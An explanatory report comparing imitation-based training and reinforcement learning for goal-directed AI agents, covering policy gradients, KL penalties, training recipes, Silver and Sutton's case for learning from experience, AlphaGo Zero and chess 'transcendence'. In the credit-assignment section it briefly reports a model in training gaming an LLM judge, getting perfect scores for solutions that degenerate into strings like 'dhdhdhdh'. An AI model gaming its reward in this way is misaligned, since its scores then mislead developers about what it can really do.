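# Reinforcement Learning and Imitation-Based Training for Goal-Directed AI Agents

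## How do imitation-based training and reinforcement learning work?

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions in an environment, such as moving a character in a game, steering a car, or searching the web and editing files for a user. Developers train agents in two main ways and usually combine them. In imitation-based training, the agent learns to reproduce actions that people or other systems took. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent attempts a task itself, gets a score for its attempts, and becomes more likely to take the actions that scored well.

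Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes an imitation-based training experiment from around 2009 by Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. Ross played the racing game SuperTuxKart while his software saved screenshots and the buttons he pressed. He then trained a neural network to predict the buttons from the screen, and the network could drive by pressing the buttons it predicted. Reinforcement learning could train a network on the same game without recordings of Ross. The network would drive, earn reward for staying on the road and moving forward, and lose reward for leaving the road.

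### Policies, trajectories and returns

Both methods produce a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. A policy is usually written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $s$ is the situation or "state", $a$ is the action, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers (parameters) in the neural network.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, illustrates the other terms with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The environment determines how fast the room warms, and the thermostat influences the environment but does not control it. A trajectory is the sequence of temperatures and actions in one run, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Many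 formulas multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1 so that early rewards count for more. The policy is partly random, and often the environment is too, so one policy can produce many trajectories. The usual measure of a policy is therefore its expected return $J(\theta)$, the average return over all the trajectories it could produce, weighted by their probabilities.

A language model fits the same scheme. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and the full output as the trajectory. The environment plays almost no role, since the next state is just the old text with the new token added. In many applications of RL to chat models, an episode is one prompt and one response, and the response gets a single score. This score is an outcome reward, which depends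 only on the final result and not on the steps that led to it. The environment plays a larger role when the model uses tools. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe an agent that sends a search query, reads a result it did not write, and acts again, seeing only part of the world's state at each step.

### The two objectives

Imitation-based training looks at recorded pairs of state and action and asks how much probability the policy gave to the action on record. It minimises the average of the negative logarithm of that probability:

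$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

An example contributes a loss of 0.69 if the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 0.5, 4.6 if the probability was 0.01, and zero if it was 1. The formula does not include reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, stress that the learner sees only what the expert did, not the reward, although the hope is that it will perform about as well as the expert. They do not assume the expert is optimal.

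Training with this loss has different names in different fields. It is called behavioural cloning when the data are recorded states and actions and the learner does no practice of its own. It is called next-token prediction when the loss is applied to each successive token of a huge text corpus, which is the standard way to pretrain a language model. It is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the data are a smaller set of chosen demonstrations, such as questions with good answers. Foster and colleagues note that the log loss they analyse for behavioural cloning is also the basis of language modelling, and Zhang and colleagues describe pretraining as behaviour cloning on web text. Lambert notes that SFT differs from pretraining in using different data, smaller batches, and a loss that usually covers only the response and not the user's prompt. The learning rate (step size) is also lower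 in SFT. The open model OLMo 2, for example, used a peak rate of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT.

RL instead maximises the expected return $J(\theta)$. This objective contains no recorded actions, so it does not penalise the policy for doing something no demonstrator did, as long as the behaviour yields a high return.

Suppose a task offers three actions, A, B and C. The demonstrators choose A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. A succeeds with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.9. The policy that minimises the imitation loss chooses each action as often as the demonstrators do, so it also succeeds 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 50% of the time. The policy that maximises expected return always chooses C and succeeds 90% of the time.

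Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, makes the conflict exact:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to outcomes that are common under $P$. With unlimited data, the imitation loss equals the KL divergence from the demonstrators to the policy plus a constant that reflects how varied the demonstrators' choices are. In the example the constant is 0.80, so no policy can have a lower loss. A policy that plays C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each would succeed on 89% of attempts, far more than the perfect imitator, but its imitation loss would be about 4.15 because it predicts the demonstrators' choices very poorly.

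### How a policy-gradient update works

Imitation has a target for every state, so the training program can compute the loss and adjust $\theta$ to reduce it. RL has no such targets, only attempts and their scores. Policy gradient algorithms, which dominate RL for language models, compute parameter changes from these scores. Lambert gives the short derivation in full.

The expected return is a sum over possible trajectories $\tau$ of probability times return, $\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$. Its gradient, meaning the direction in which to move $\theta$ so that the sum rises fastest, involves only $\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)$, since the return of a given trajectory does not depend on $\theta$. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ then turns the sum into an average over trajectories that the policy itself generates, and an average is something one can estimate by running attempts.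 Finally, the log-probability of a trajectory splits into terms for the starting state, for the environment's responses and for the policy's choices. Only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$, so everything else drops out:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The agent makes an attempt, and the trainer then raises the log-probability of each action it took in proportion to how well the attempt went. The trainer doesn't need a formula for the environment or a derivative of the reward, so the reward can come from a program that checks whether a test passed.

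This raw version is noisy. If every attempt scores between 8 and 10, the update pushes up everything the policy tried, and only the differences carry information. Practitioners therefore replace the return with the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than the policy's average from the same state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the policy picks the action. Subtracting $V(s)$ from $Q(s,a)$ reduces the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its expected value. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and actions with a negative advantage become less likely.

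A training step for a language model on one prompt works roughly as follows. The model writes several responses, and a checker or a learned reward model scores each one. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a simple method, computes each response's advantage by subtracting the mean score of the other responses from its own score. If one of four responses is correct (score 1) and the other three are wrong (score 0), the correct response has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1/3. The program multiplies each response's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability, averages these products, and uses the result to update the model. Every token in a response gets the same advantage in this method, so a single score for a long attempt gives little information about which steps led to it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used refinement, can estimate a separate advantage for each token.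 It also stops rewarding a change once the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one moves past a set limit.

Back to the three actions, starting RL from the perfect imitator. The policy turns three raw scores, the logits, into probabilities, and for each logit the expected gradient works out as the action's current probability times its advantage. The average success rate is 0.5, which gives:

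| Action | Probability | Success rate | Advantage | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.04 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.04 |

C is twice as far above average as B is below it, but the policy tries C half as often, so the two pushes are the same size. One step with a learning rate of 1 changes the shares to about 70.3%, 19.3% and 10.4% and raises the success rate from 50% to 50.3%. Many more steps move the policy towards C. If the imitator had given C a probability of exactly zero, the policy would never have tried C, so the gradient on C would also have been zero.

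The imitation gradient on all three logits is zero at the same starting point, since the policy already matches the data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) gives one formula for both kinds of update, which averages a weight times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the tokens of examples from some source. For SFT, the examples are the demonstrations and every token has the same weight. For a policy gradient, the examples are the policy's own attempts and the weight is the advantage, which can be negative. Plain SFT has no negative weights, so it can lower the probability of a bad response only by raising the probability of something else.

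### On-policy data and the KL penalty

Zhao and colleagues call learning on-policy when the trajectories come from the current version of the model, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else, such as people, a stronger model, or an earlier version of the same model. SFT is normally off-policy. Policy-gradient RL is on-policy or nearly so, since trainers often take a few steps on one batch before generating a new one. But some RL methods are off-policy, such as Deep Q-Networks, which became known for playing video games and learn from stored past attempts. Imitation can also be on-policy, as when a model imitates a teacher on text that the model itself has written. An experiment that compares ordinary SFT with ordinary RL therefore changes both the objective and the source of the data, which matters when interpreting many of the results on the subject.

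KL divergence returns here in another role. RL on a language model starts from a network that can already do a great deal, and a reward is often only a rough stand-in for what the developers want. Many methods therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, or reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

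A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it began. In the three-action task, with the imitator as the reference and $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy plays C about 49% of the time and A about 46%, instead of always playing C, and succeeds on roughly 69% of attempts. RL with this penalty is a compromise between earning reward and staying close to an imitator. Lambert reports that many developers now switch the penalty off when training on reasoning problems.

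### The usual order of training

Language models normally learn by imitation first, in pretraining and then SFT, and then by RL. According to Understanding AI, this order is practical because language is too complex to learn from rewards alone, and RL has nothing to reinforce until imitation has trained the model well enough to succeed some of the time.

Published recipes have become more complicated than that outline. In Lambert's account, the early standard, set by OpenAI's InstructGPT, was to fine-tune a pretrained model with SFT on about 10,000 examples, train a reward model on human comparisons between responses, and then run RL against that reward model. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the research institute Ai2, used about a million SFT examples, many of them written by other models, then about a million pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and finally RL on some 10,000 prompts whose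 answers a program could check. The Chinese company DeepSeek alternated between SFT and RL to train its reasoning model R1, so much of the data R1 imitated came from models already trained with RL. DeepSeek took more than 100,000 worked solutions from an earlier RL-trained model, fine-tuned its base model on them, and ran large-scale RL. It then filtered the results into about 800,000 examples for another round of SFT and finished with more RL.

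By 2026 several developers had added a further stage. They train a separate specialist model for each domain with SFT and heavy RL, then merge the skills by distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of others. Xiaomi was the first to document the modern version, used for MiMo-V2-Flash, in which the student learns from its teachers on text the student writes. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. This account is based mostly on open models, because the makers of the leading closed models have not published full details. In all of these recipes RL starts from a network already trained by imitation, and a claim that "RL" beats "SFT" for language models is usually about two ways of further training the same pretrained base.

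### What makes an agent goal-directed

The training objectives describe how training changes a network's parameters, but they don't specify what the finished network computes. A policy trained on reward therefore does not necessarily have reward as its goal, and a policy trained by imitation may have goals. In this report, a goal-directed agent is a system whose actions are well predicted, including in new situations, by assuming that it selects them for their effect on some outcome. This definition is based on behaviour, so it does not presuppose which training methods produce goals.

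The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that ascribing goals to a system is justified when doing so helps to predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a formal measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese placed at random to its left or right. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, we can predict its moves far better than chance by assuming that it is trying to get the cheese. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, but that assumption does not help predict its moves. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a weak agent may pursue an outcome and miss it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem against purely behavioural tests.

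The definition of goal-directedness doesn't mention training. A network that accurately cloned the cheese-seeking mouse's behavior, wherever the cheese was, would be exactly as goal-directed as the mouse. A network trained by RL in a grid where the cheese was always on the left could earn full reward by going left every time, and would keep going left after someone moved the cheese.

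## Why is reinforcement learning said to suit capable agents?

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, makes the best-known recent case for RL. Silver led the RL team at Google DeepMind for more than a decade and helped build AlphaGo and AlphaZero, its board-game programs. Sutton invented many of RL's main techniques and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. They argue that imitating people gives an AI system broad competence but probably can't, on its own, make it superhuman in many important subjects. They expect future agents to learn mostly from experience, meaning data an agent generates by acting in its environment.

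Their paper and Sutton's later interviews make six claims for RL:

- It optimises results instead of resemblance to a demonstrator.
- What the demonstrators know does not limit it.
- It trains the agent on situations that the agent itself brings about.
- It learns from failures.
- It gives credit to early steps that pay off late.
- Its data improve as the agent does.

These depend on different parts of the training method, and an agent can have some of them without the others, though advocates usually present them together.

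### Results instead of resemblance

Sutton made the first claim most bluntly in *Richard Sutton* (2025), a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a language model learns what a person did in some situation, with the implicit suggestion that it should do the same. He argued that nothing in this training defines a good action. In RL, the right action is the one that gets reward, so an agent can check its beliefs about what to do against what happens. Patel objected that language models do have a goal, to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal because predicting a token doesn't change the world.

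This argument describes pretraining and SFT well, but most current language models have also been trained with RL. Patel pointed to the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but held that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning with known rules than to learning how the physical world responds. His objection to language models therefore rests more on where they start and what they learn from than on whether they have a goal.

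### The limits of demonstrators and raters

Silver and Sutton give two reasons to expect human data to stop being useful. Developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong agent. Existing data also don't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered yet.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. Its RL algorithm then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system, and AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the Olympiad. This is good evidence that an agent can generate a thousand times as much data as humans gave it, but weaker evidence that an agent can do without human data, since AlphaProof started with some.

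RL can still leave the human limit in place. Silver and Sutton say that rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences, usually put an impenetrable ceiling on performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. In the three-action task from the previous section, suppose raters guess that A succeeds 60% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. RL on those ratings would settle on A, which really succeeds 50% of the time, while RL on actual outcomes would settle on C, which succeeds 90% of the time. "Impenetrable" is probably too strong, because people can often recognise a better solution than they could have produced. Performance is then limited by what the raters can recognise, which may be well above what they can do.

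Silver and Sutton instead want "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment. A language tutor's reward could be the student's exam results, and a materials scientist's could be the measured strength of a sample. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting consequences. Someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who judges the recipe in advance does not.

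By the same reasoning, Silver and Sutton expect agents to think in ways that people don't. Language models learned to reason step by step from human text, and Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for computation. A model that imitates human reasoning can also repeat its mistakes. If it were trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, it might explain a physical problem by spirits, and if trained on thought from 300 years ago, by Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond these explanations by making predictions and running experiments, so an agent would need to do the same. Silver and Sutton suggest that it could learn a world model, which predicts the effects of its actions, and use it to plan.

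### Learning from the agent's own experience

A chat model mostly handles short episodes, and little carries over from one to the next. Silver and Sutton propose that agents should live in "streams" of experience lasting months or years. A health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices could follow sleep and activity over many months and adapt its advice. Agents would also act outside the chat window by running code, operating a computer, or controlling a telescope or a robotic arm.

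Sutton wants this because of what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for developers to teach an agent everything in advance. The agent therefore has to learn the habits of a particular client or workplace while it works. Demonstrations don't help at that stage because nobody supplies the correct action for each moment. An agent that trains on its own attempts also faces the situations its mistakes lead to, which a skilled demonstrator may never face.

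However, developers usually don't use RL for continual learning in language models. They run RL for a while, stop, and release a model with fixed parameters. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* proposes a different kind of RL, in which agents keep learning from streams of experience.

The claim about improving data is easiest to see in self-play, where a program plays games against itself. When the player improves, so does its opponent, so the games keep getting harder. A fixed set of demonstrations doesn't get harder, and Silver and Sutton expect a strengthening agent to outgrow any static method of generating synthetic data too. But the environment has to supply new challenges for the agent to keep learning. With REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, the simple method described earlier, a model that solves every problem in a set on every attempt gets an advantage of zero each time and learns nothing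 more from them.

Trial-and-error learning lets an agent do less of what fails, but with a simple right-or-wrong score, this method learns from failures only by comparing them with successes. If every attempt at a problem fails, the advantages are again all zero.

### Credit for steps that pay off late

Many goals require steps that bring no immediate benefit or temporarily make things worse. Silver and Sutton say an RL agent can choose such steps because it maximises long-term success. Patel asked Sutton how this could work for someone founding a company, who might wait ten years for the reward. Sutton's answer was temporal difference (TD) learning, a method he developed.

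The agent learns a value function $V(s)$, which predicts the return from each situation, and compares its predictions from one step to the next:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\delta_t$ is the TD error. The error is positive when the outcome is better than the agent predicted. The agent then makes the action more likely and raises its estimate for the situation in which it took that action.

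In chess the only reward comes at the end, so $r = 0$ for a move in the middle of the game. With $\gamma = 1$, if the predicted chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after the player captures a piece, the error is +0.10 and the move gets credit immediately. A move that gives up a piece but raises the prediction by the same amount gets the same credit. Sutton, who plays chess, said he had always been impressed that AlphaZero would sacrifice pieces for a better position. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro used TD learning to train TD-Gammon, which reached master level at backgammon.

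It is less clear that this works for a start-up. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, does not find Sutton's answer compelling and thinks that people handle such distant goals by something other than RL (*Animals vs Ghosts*, 2025). One difficulty is that a value function needs experience of comparable situations before it predicts well. A backgammon program can get that experience by playing an enormous number of games, but a founder cannot start thousands of companies to get it.

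Many RL methods for language models, including leave-one-out, have no value function and apply one advantage to the whole response. Karpathy criticised this in another interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy* (2025). If a model makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem and three reach the right answer, training makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including those in wrong turns the model took before it found the solution. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", since a long attempt yields a single number.

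The problem is noise more than bias. A wrong turn that lowers the chance of success will show up more often in failed attempts, so the updates eventually make it less likely, but this takes many attempts. Scoring each step separately would help, but Karpathy explained why that is hard to automate. In one case where a language model was the judge, the model in training suddenly got perfect scores for solutions that began sensibly and then turned into strings like "dhdhdhdh". Karpathy still thinks that RL improves on imitation alone, because a model can keep raising its score without expert solutions to copy and may find solutions that no person would.

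### The "reward is enough" hypothesis

In the 2021 paper *Reward is enough*, written with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, Silver and Sutton had defended the more general hypothesis that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward. As *Welcome to the Era of Experience* summarises the reasoning, even a simple goal may require many skills in a complex enough environment. A squirrel that maximises the nuts it eats, for example, has to see, climb, remember where it buried them, and avoid predators.

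The hypothesis doesn't rule out human data. Silver and Sutton note that the environment may contain people and that the reward may come from human feedback. The hypothesis also concerns what abilities an agent would need to maximise reward, and gives little indication of how long it would take to learn them. A squirrel, for example, doesn't have to learn all of its abilities from scratch, because it inherits some that evolved over many generations.

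A single reward also suits a general assistant poorly, because the assistant should pursue whatever its user wants. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to combine grounded signals according to the user's goal. If the user wanted to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent would maximise this combination, and the user's reported satisfaction would be used to correct the network gradually. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the agent's goals will match the user's.

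Sutton told Patel that his ideal agent's model of the world should learn from everything the agent senses, with reward a small but crucial part. So he too relies heavily on learning by prediction. He disagrees with the builders of language models about what the system should predict. He wants it to predict the consequences of its own actions, while language models predict what a person would write next.

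### Imitation as a starting point

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel accepts several of Sutton's criticisms but denies that developers must choose between imitation and experience. He borrows a comparison from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who likened pretraining data to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels will run out, but an economy could not have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. Similarly, Patel argues, RL from scratch could not have produced a model that writes whole applications, because it would have had no successes to reinforce.

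Patel also argues that imitation is just RL with episodes one token long. The mathematics partly supports him. If the model gets a reward of 1 for matching the recorded token $a^*$ and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is $\pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)$, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s) = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)$$

For a single example, this points in the same direction as the imitation update, but over many examples the two lead to different behaviour. In the three-action task, a learner rewarded for matching would always choose A, the demonstrators' most common choice, while an imitator would keep their 70/20/10 split. Also, in pretraining the corpus supplies the next piece of text whatever the model guessed. The model is therefore never trained on the consequences of its choices, which is what Sutton objects to.

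Sutton says that animals learn by trial and error and by prediction, with no examples of correct behaviour, and that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Karpathy agrees that animals don't do supervised learning, but he points out that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, which it couldn't do if it had to begin with random muscle movements. Evolution has already given it a powerful starting point. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain on internet text instead, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". Patel replied that human DNA is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution may supply a way of learning more than knowledge, and Karpathy largely agreed. If so, the zebra example supports giving agents a good starting point, but not necessarily one made of human text.

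At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, as part of the Universe project. It had no pretrained language model and was meant to learn by trial and error, but random typing and clicking earned reward too rarely for it to learn. Developers now train computer-using agents on top of language models, and these agents are far more competent. Computing power and network designs have also improved since then, so pretraining may not explain all of the improvement, but it directly addresses the rarity of reward.

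In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton observed that methods using growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. His argument is historical, and he did not claim that starting from human knowledge must fail. He told Patel that researchers who start with human knowledge tend to get locked into it, though he called this explanation speculation. His favourite example is AlphaZero, which learned without human games and beat AlphaGo, which had started from them. Patel replied that AlphaGo was superhuman too, so its human data cannot have done much harm. Karpathy added that Go is a simple, closed environment and a poor guide to messier ones.

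Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, gives RL a smaller role than any of them. In a 2016 lecture he compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning to predict unlabelled data is the cake itself, supervised learning is the icing and RL is the cherry. He ranked RL last because, as Karpathy and Patel also later argued, a reward carries very little information.

### A company built on the strong claim

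Silver has since left DeepMind to test the strong version of the argument. He registered Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, in November 2025. The company aims to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) says the plan is to extend AlphaZero's method to general knowledge, without large sets of human data. Exame reports that by late April 2026 Silver had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, though the company had no established commercial product.

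In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. In September it gave six senior recruits the title of cofounder, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. The recruits came from DeepMind, the AI company InstaDeep and the venture firm Flying Fish.

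The funding reflects investors' confidence in Silver, but it isn't evidence that the method works outside games. AlphaZero learned games with exact rules and clear results, and it could easily play many practice games. Silver and Sutton themselves write that earlier RL agents never made the leap from such simulations to open-ended problems. Other developers used human data to get around this difficulty, but Ineffable Intelligence has to overcome it without that data.

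### Which properties can experiments test?

Experiments can test all six claims on particular tasks, but simply comparing SFT with RL would mix the claims together. Two kinds of imitation help separate them because both use the agent's own attempts. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model shows what it would have done at each step of the agent's attempt. In filtered imitation, the agent makes many attempts, a checker discards the failures, and SFT trains the agent on the rest.

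| Claimed property | Does imitation on the agent's own attempts have it? | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Optimises results | Filtered imitation does; distillation aims to match the teacher | Compare success rates from the same starting model |
| Can exceed demonstrators | Filtered imitation can; distillation has the teacher as its target | Compare the agent with its best demonstrator |
| Trains on situations the agent brings about | Yes, both | Give the same teacher's advice on the teacher's attempts or on the student's |
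| Learns from failures | Distillation can, through the teacher's corrections; filtered imitation discards them | Leave failed attempts out of the RL updates |
| Gives credit to early steps | Distillation gives advice at each step; filtered imitation treats all steps alike | Lengthen the delay between the decisive step and the reward |
| Data improve with the agent | Yes, if the agent keeps making new attempts | Compare fresh attempts with a fixed set from an early version |

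Filtered imitation is very close to RL. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the basic policy-gradient formula multiplies the gradient of every failed attempt by zero, leaving only the imitation gradient on the successes. For a single task, one step of the simplest RL method is therefore the same as one step of SFT on the agent's fresh successes, apart from step size. The reward still determines which attempts the agent imitates.

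The broadest claims are much harder to test. "Reward is enough" sets no limit on experience or computing power, so a defender could answer any failure by saying the agent needed more of both. Sutton predicts that systems trained purely from experience will overtake those that start from human text. This can be tested, but only once someone has built a system trained purely from experience for open-ended work.

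## Can an imitator become better than those it learned from?

The best-known evidence for Silver and Sutton's doubt that imitation alone can make a system superhuman comes from the board game Go. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go only by playing against itself, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. To see what human games would have added, they trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves of amateurs on KGS, an online Go server. They tested both networks on professionals' moves, which neither had trained on. The table gives the results for both networks and for a larger one they trained longer by self-play. A "block" is a group of layers in the network.

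| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | Human games, 3 days | 54.3% |
| 20 blocks | Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% |
| 40 blocks | Self-play, 40 days | 51.3% |

The human-trained network was the best predictor of professional moves, but the self-play version beat it at Go within the first 24 hours of training. Predicting experts well and playing well are therefore different skills, though they overlap a great deal. The self-play networks were trained without human games and still chose the professional's move about half the time, because many expert moves are good moves. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and later it played previously unknown variations more often than those.

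AlphaGo Zero's more famous result is its 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. That match is weaker evidence about the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design. Silver and colleagues estimated that two changes to the design each added roughly 600 Elo points. (On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means about a 75% chance of winning.) Comparing the two 20-block networks removes this difference. But the human games used there came from amateurs, so the comparison doesn't show how strong an imitator of the world's best players would have been.

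### AlphaGo Zero imitated its own search

The self-play network was an imitator too. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero ran a Monte Carlo tree search, which explored 1,600 possible continuations of the game. At each step of a continuation, the search favoured moves that the network considered likely, moves that had led to good positions so far, and moves it had rarely tried. The network then estimated who was winning in the position it reached, and the search used this estimate to update the average value of every move on the way there. The share of continuations that went through each move gave a set of probabilities $\pi$. These usually picked stronger moves than the network's own probabilities $p$. Training then minimised this loss:

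$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the winner of the game, $v$ is the network's prediction of the winner, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The middle term is the usual imitation loss, with the search as the demonstrator. The human-trained network used the same loss, except that $\pi$ was 1 for the move the person played and the winner-prediction term had a smaller weight. So the experiment mostly compared a network that imitated amateurs with one that imitated an improved version of itself.

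Suppose a search in the three-action task gave action C 1,400 of its 1,600 simulations, A 150 and B 50. A network that matched these shares would succeed 84% of the time, compared with 50% for one that matched the human demonstrators. The next search would start from the better network and could improve on it again. The network can keep improving without outdoing its teacher, because the teacher is the network plus search and gets stronger whenever the network does.

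Reward influences AlphaGo Zero's moves through the search. The network learns to evaluate positions from the results of games, and the search uses those evaluations to decide which moves to prefer. AlphaGo Zero is therefore an RL system, although its move probabilities are trained with an imitation loss rather than a policy gradient.

Search also accounts for much of the playing strength. In the final tournament, the 40-block AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. The same network had a rating of 3,055 without search, when it always played the move it gave the highest probability. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would almost never win a game against the full program. The network alone was also slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version that beat the European champion, which used search and was rated 3,144.

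*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to other games with AlphaZero. In 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. It also won 90 of 100 games against the shogi program Elmo. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) later measured how much search contributes in chess. In the paper's tournament, AlphaZero's move probabilities alone earned a rating of 1,777, and a search of 400 simulations per move raised this to 2,470.

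This kind of search needs exact rules so that the program can work out what would happen after any move. Most workplaces and websites don't have such rules, so a developer who wants a better teacher for an agent there usually has to find one another way.

### Averaging out individual mistakes

One way past the demonstrators needs neither reward nor search. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when a model trained only to imitate several experts can outperform the best of them. They first proved that plain imitation can't do it under certain assumptions. Suppose $k$ experts supply the data, and each is equally likely to have made the recorded choice in any situation. With unlimited data, the imitator $\hat f$ learns the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected reward $R$ is then the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's:

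$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

The assumption that every expert acts equally often in every situation matters. If one doctor treats only heart patients and another only lung patients, and each is poor at the other's work, an imitator trained on their records would learn to treat hearts well from one and lungs well from the other. It could then do better than either doctor on a ward with both kinds of patient. Zhang and colleagues leave this case for future work.

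They found a second exception in how the model chooses its actions. A model can sample from the probabilities it has learned, or it can first sharpen them with a setting called temperature, $\tau$. A common form of sharpening raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the model almost always picks the action with the highest learned probability, which works like a majority vote among the experts.

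For example, suppose two chess players each find the right move 40% of the time in some position. The other 60% of the time, one player makes a particular mistake and the other makes a different one. The average of the two gives 40% to the right move and 30% to each mistake. A model that samples from this average does no better than either player, but a model that always picks the most likely move is right every time. At temperature $\tau = 0.5$, the model would be right about 47% of the time.

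Zhang and colleagues tested this by training language-model-style networks of 50 million parameters on the written moves of human chess games from Lichess. The training data did not include the rules or the players' ratings, and each network learned only from games by players rated below a set limit. At a temperature close to zero, the networks with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at about 1,500, well above anyone in their training data. At normal temperature, they did not exceed their limits.

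The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. According to Stockfish, lowering the temperature raised the 1,000-limit network's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the explanation that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

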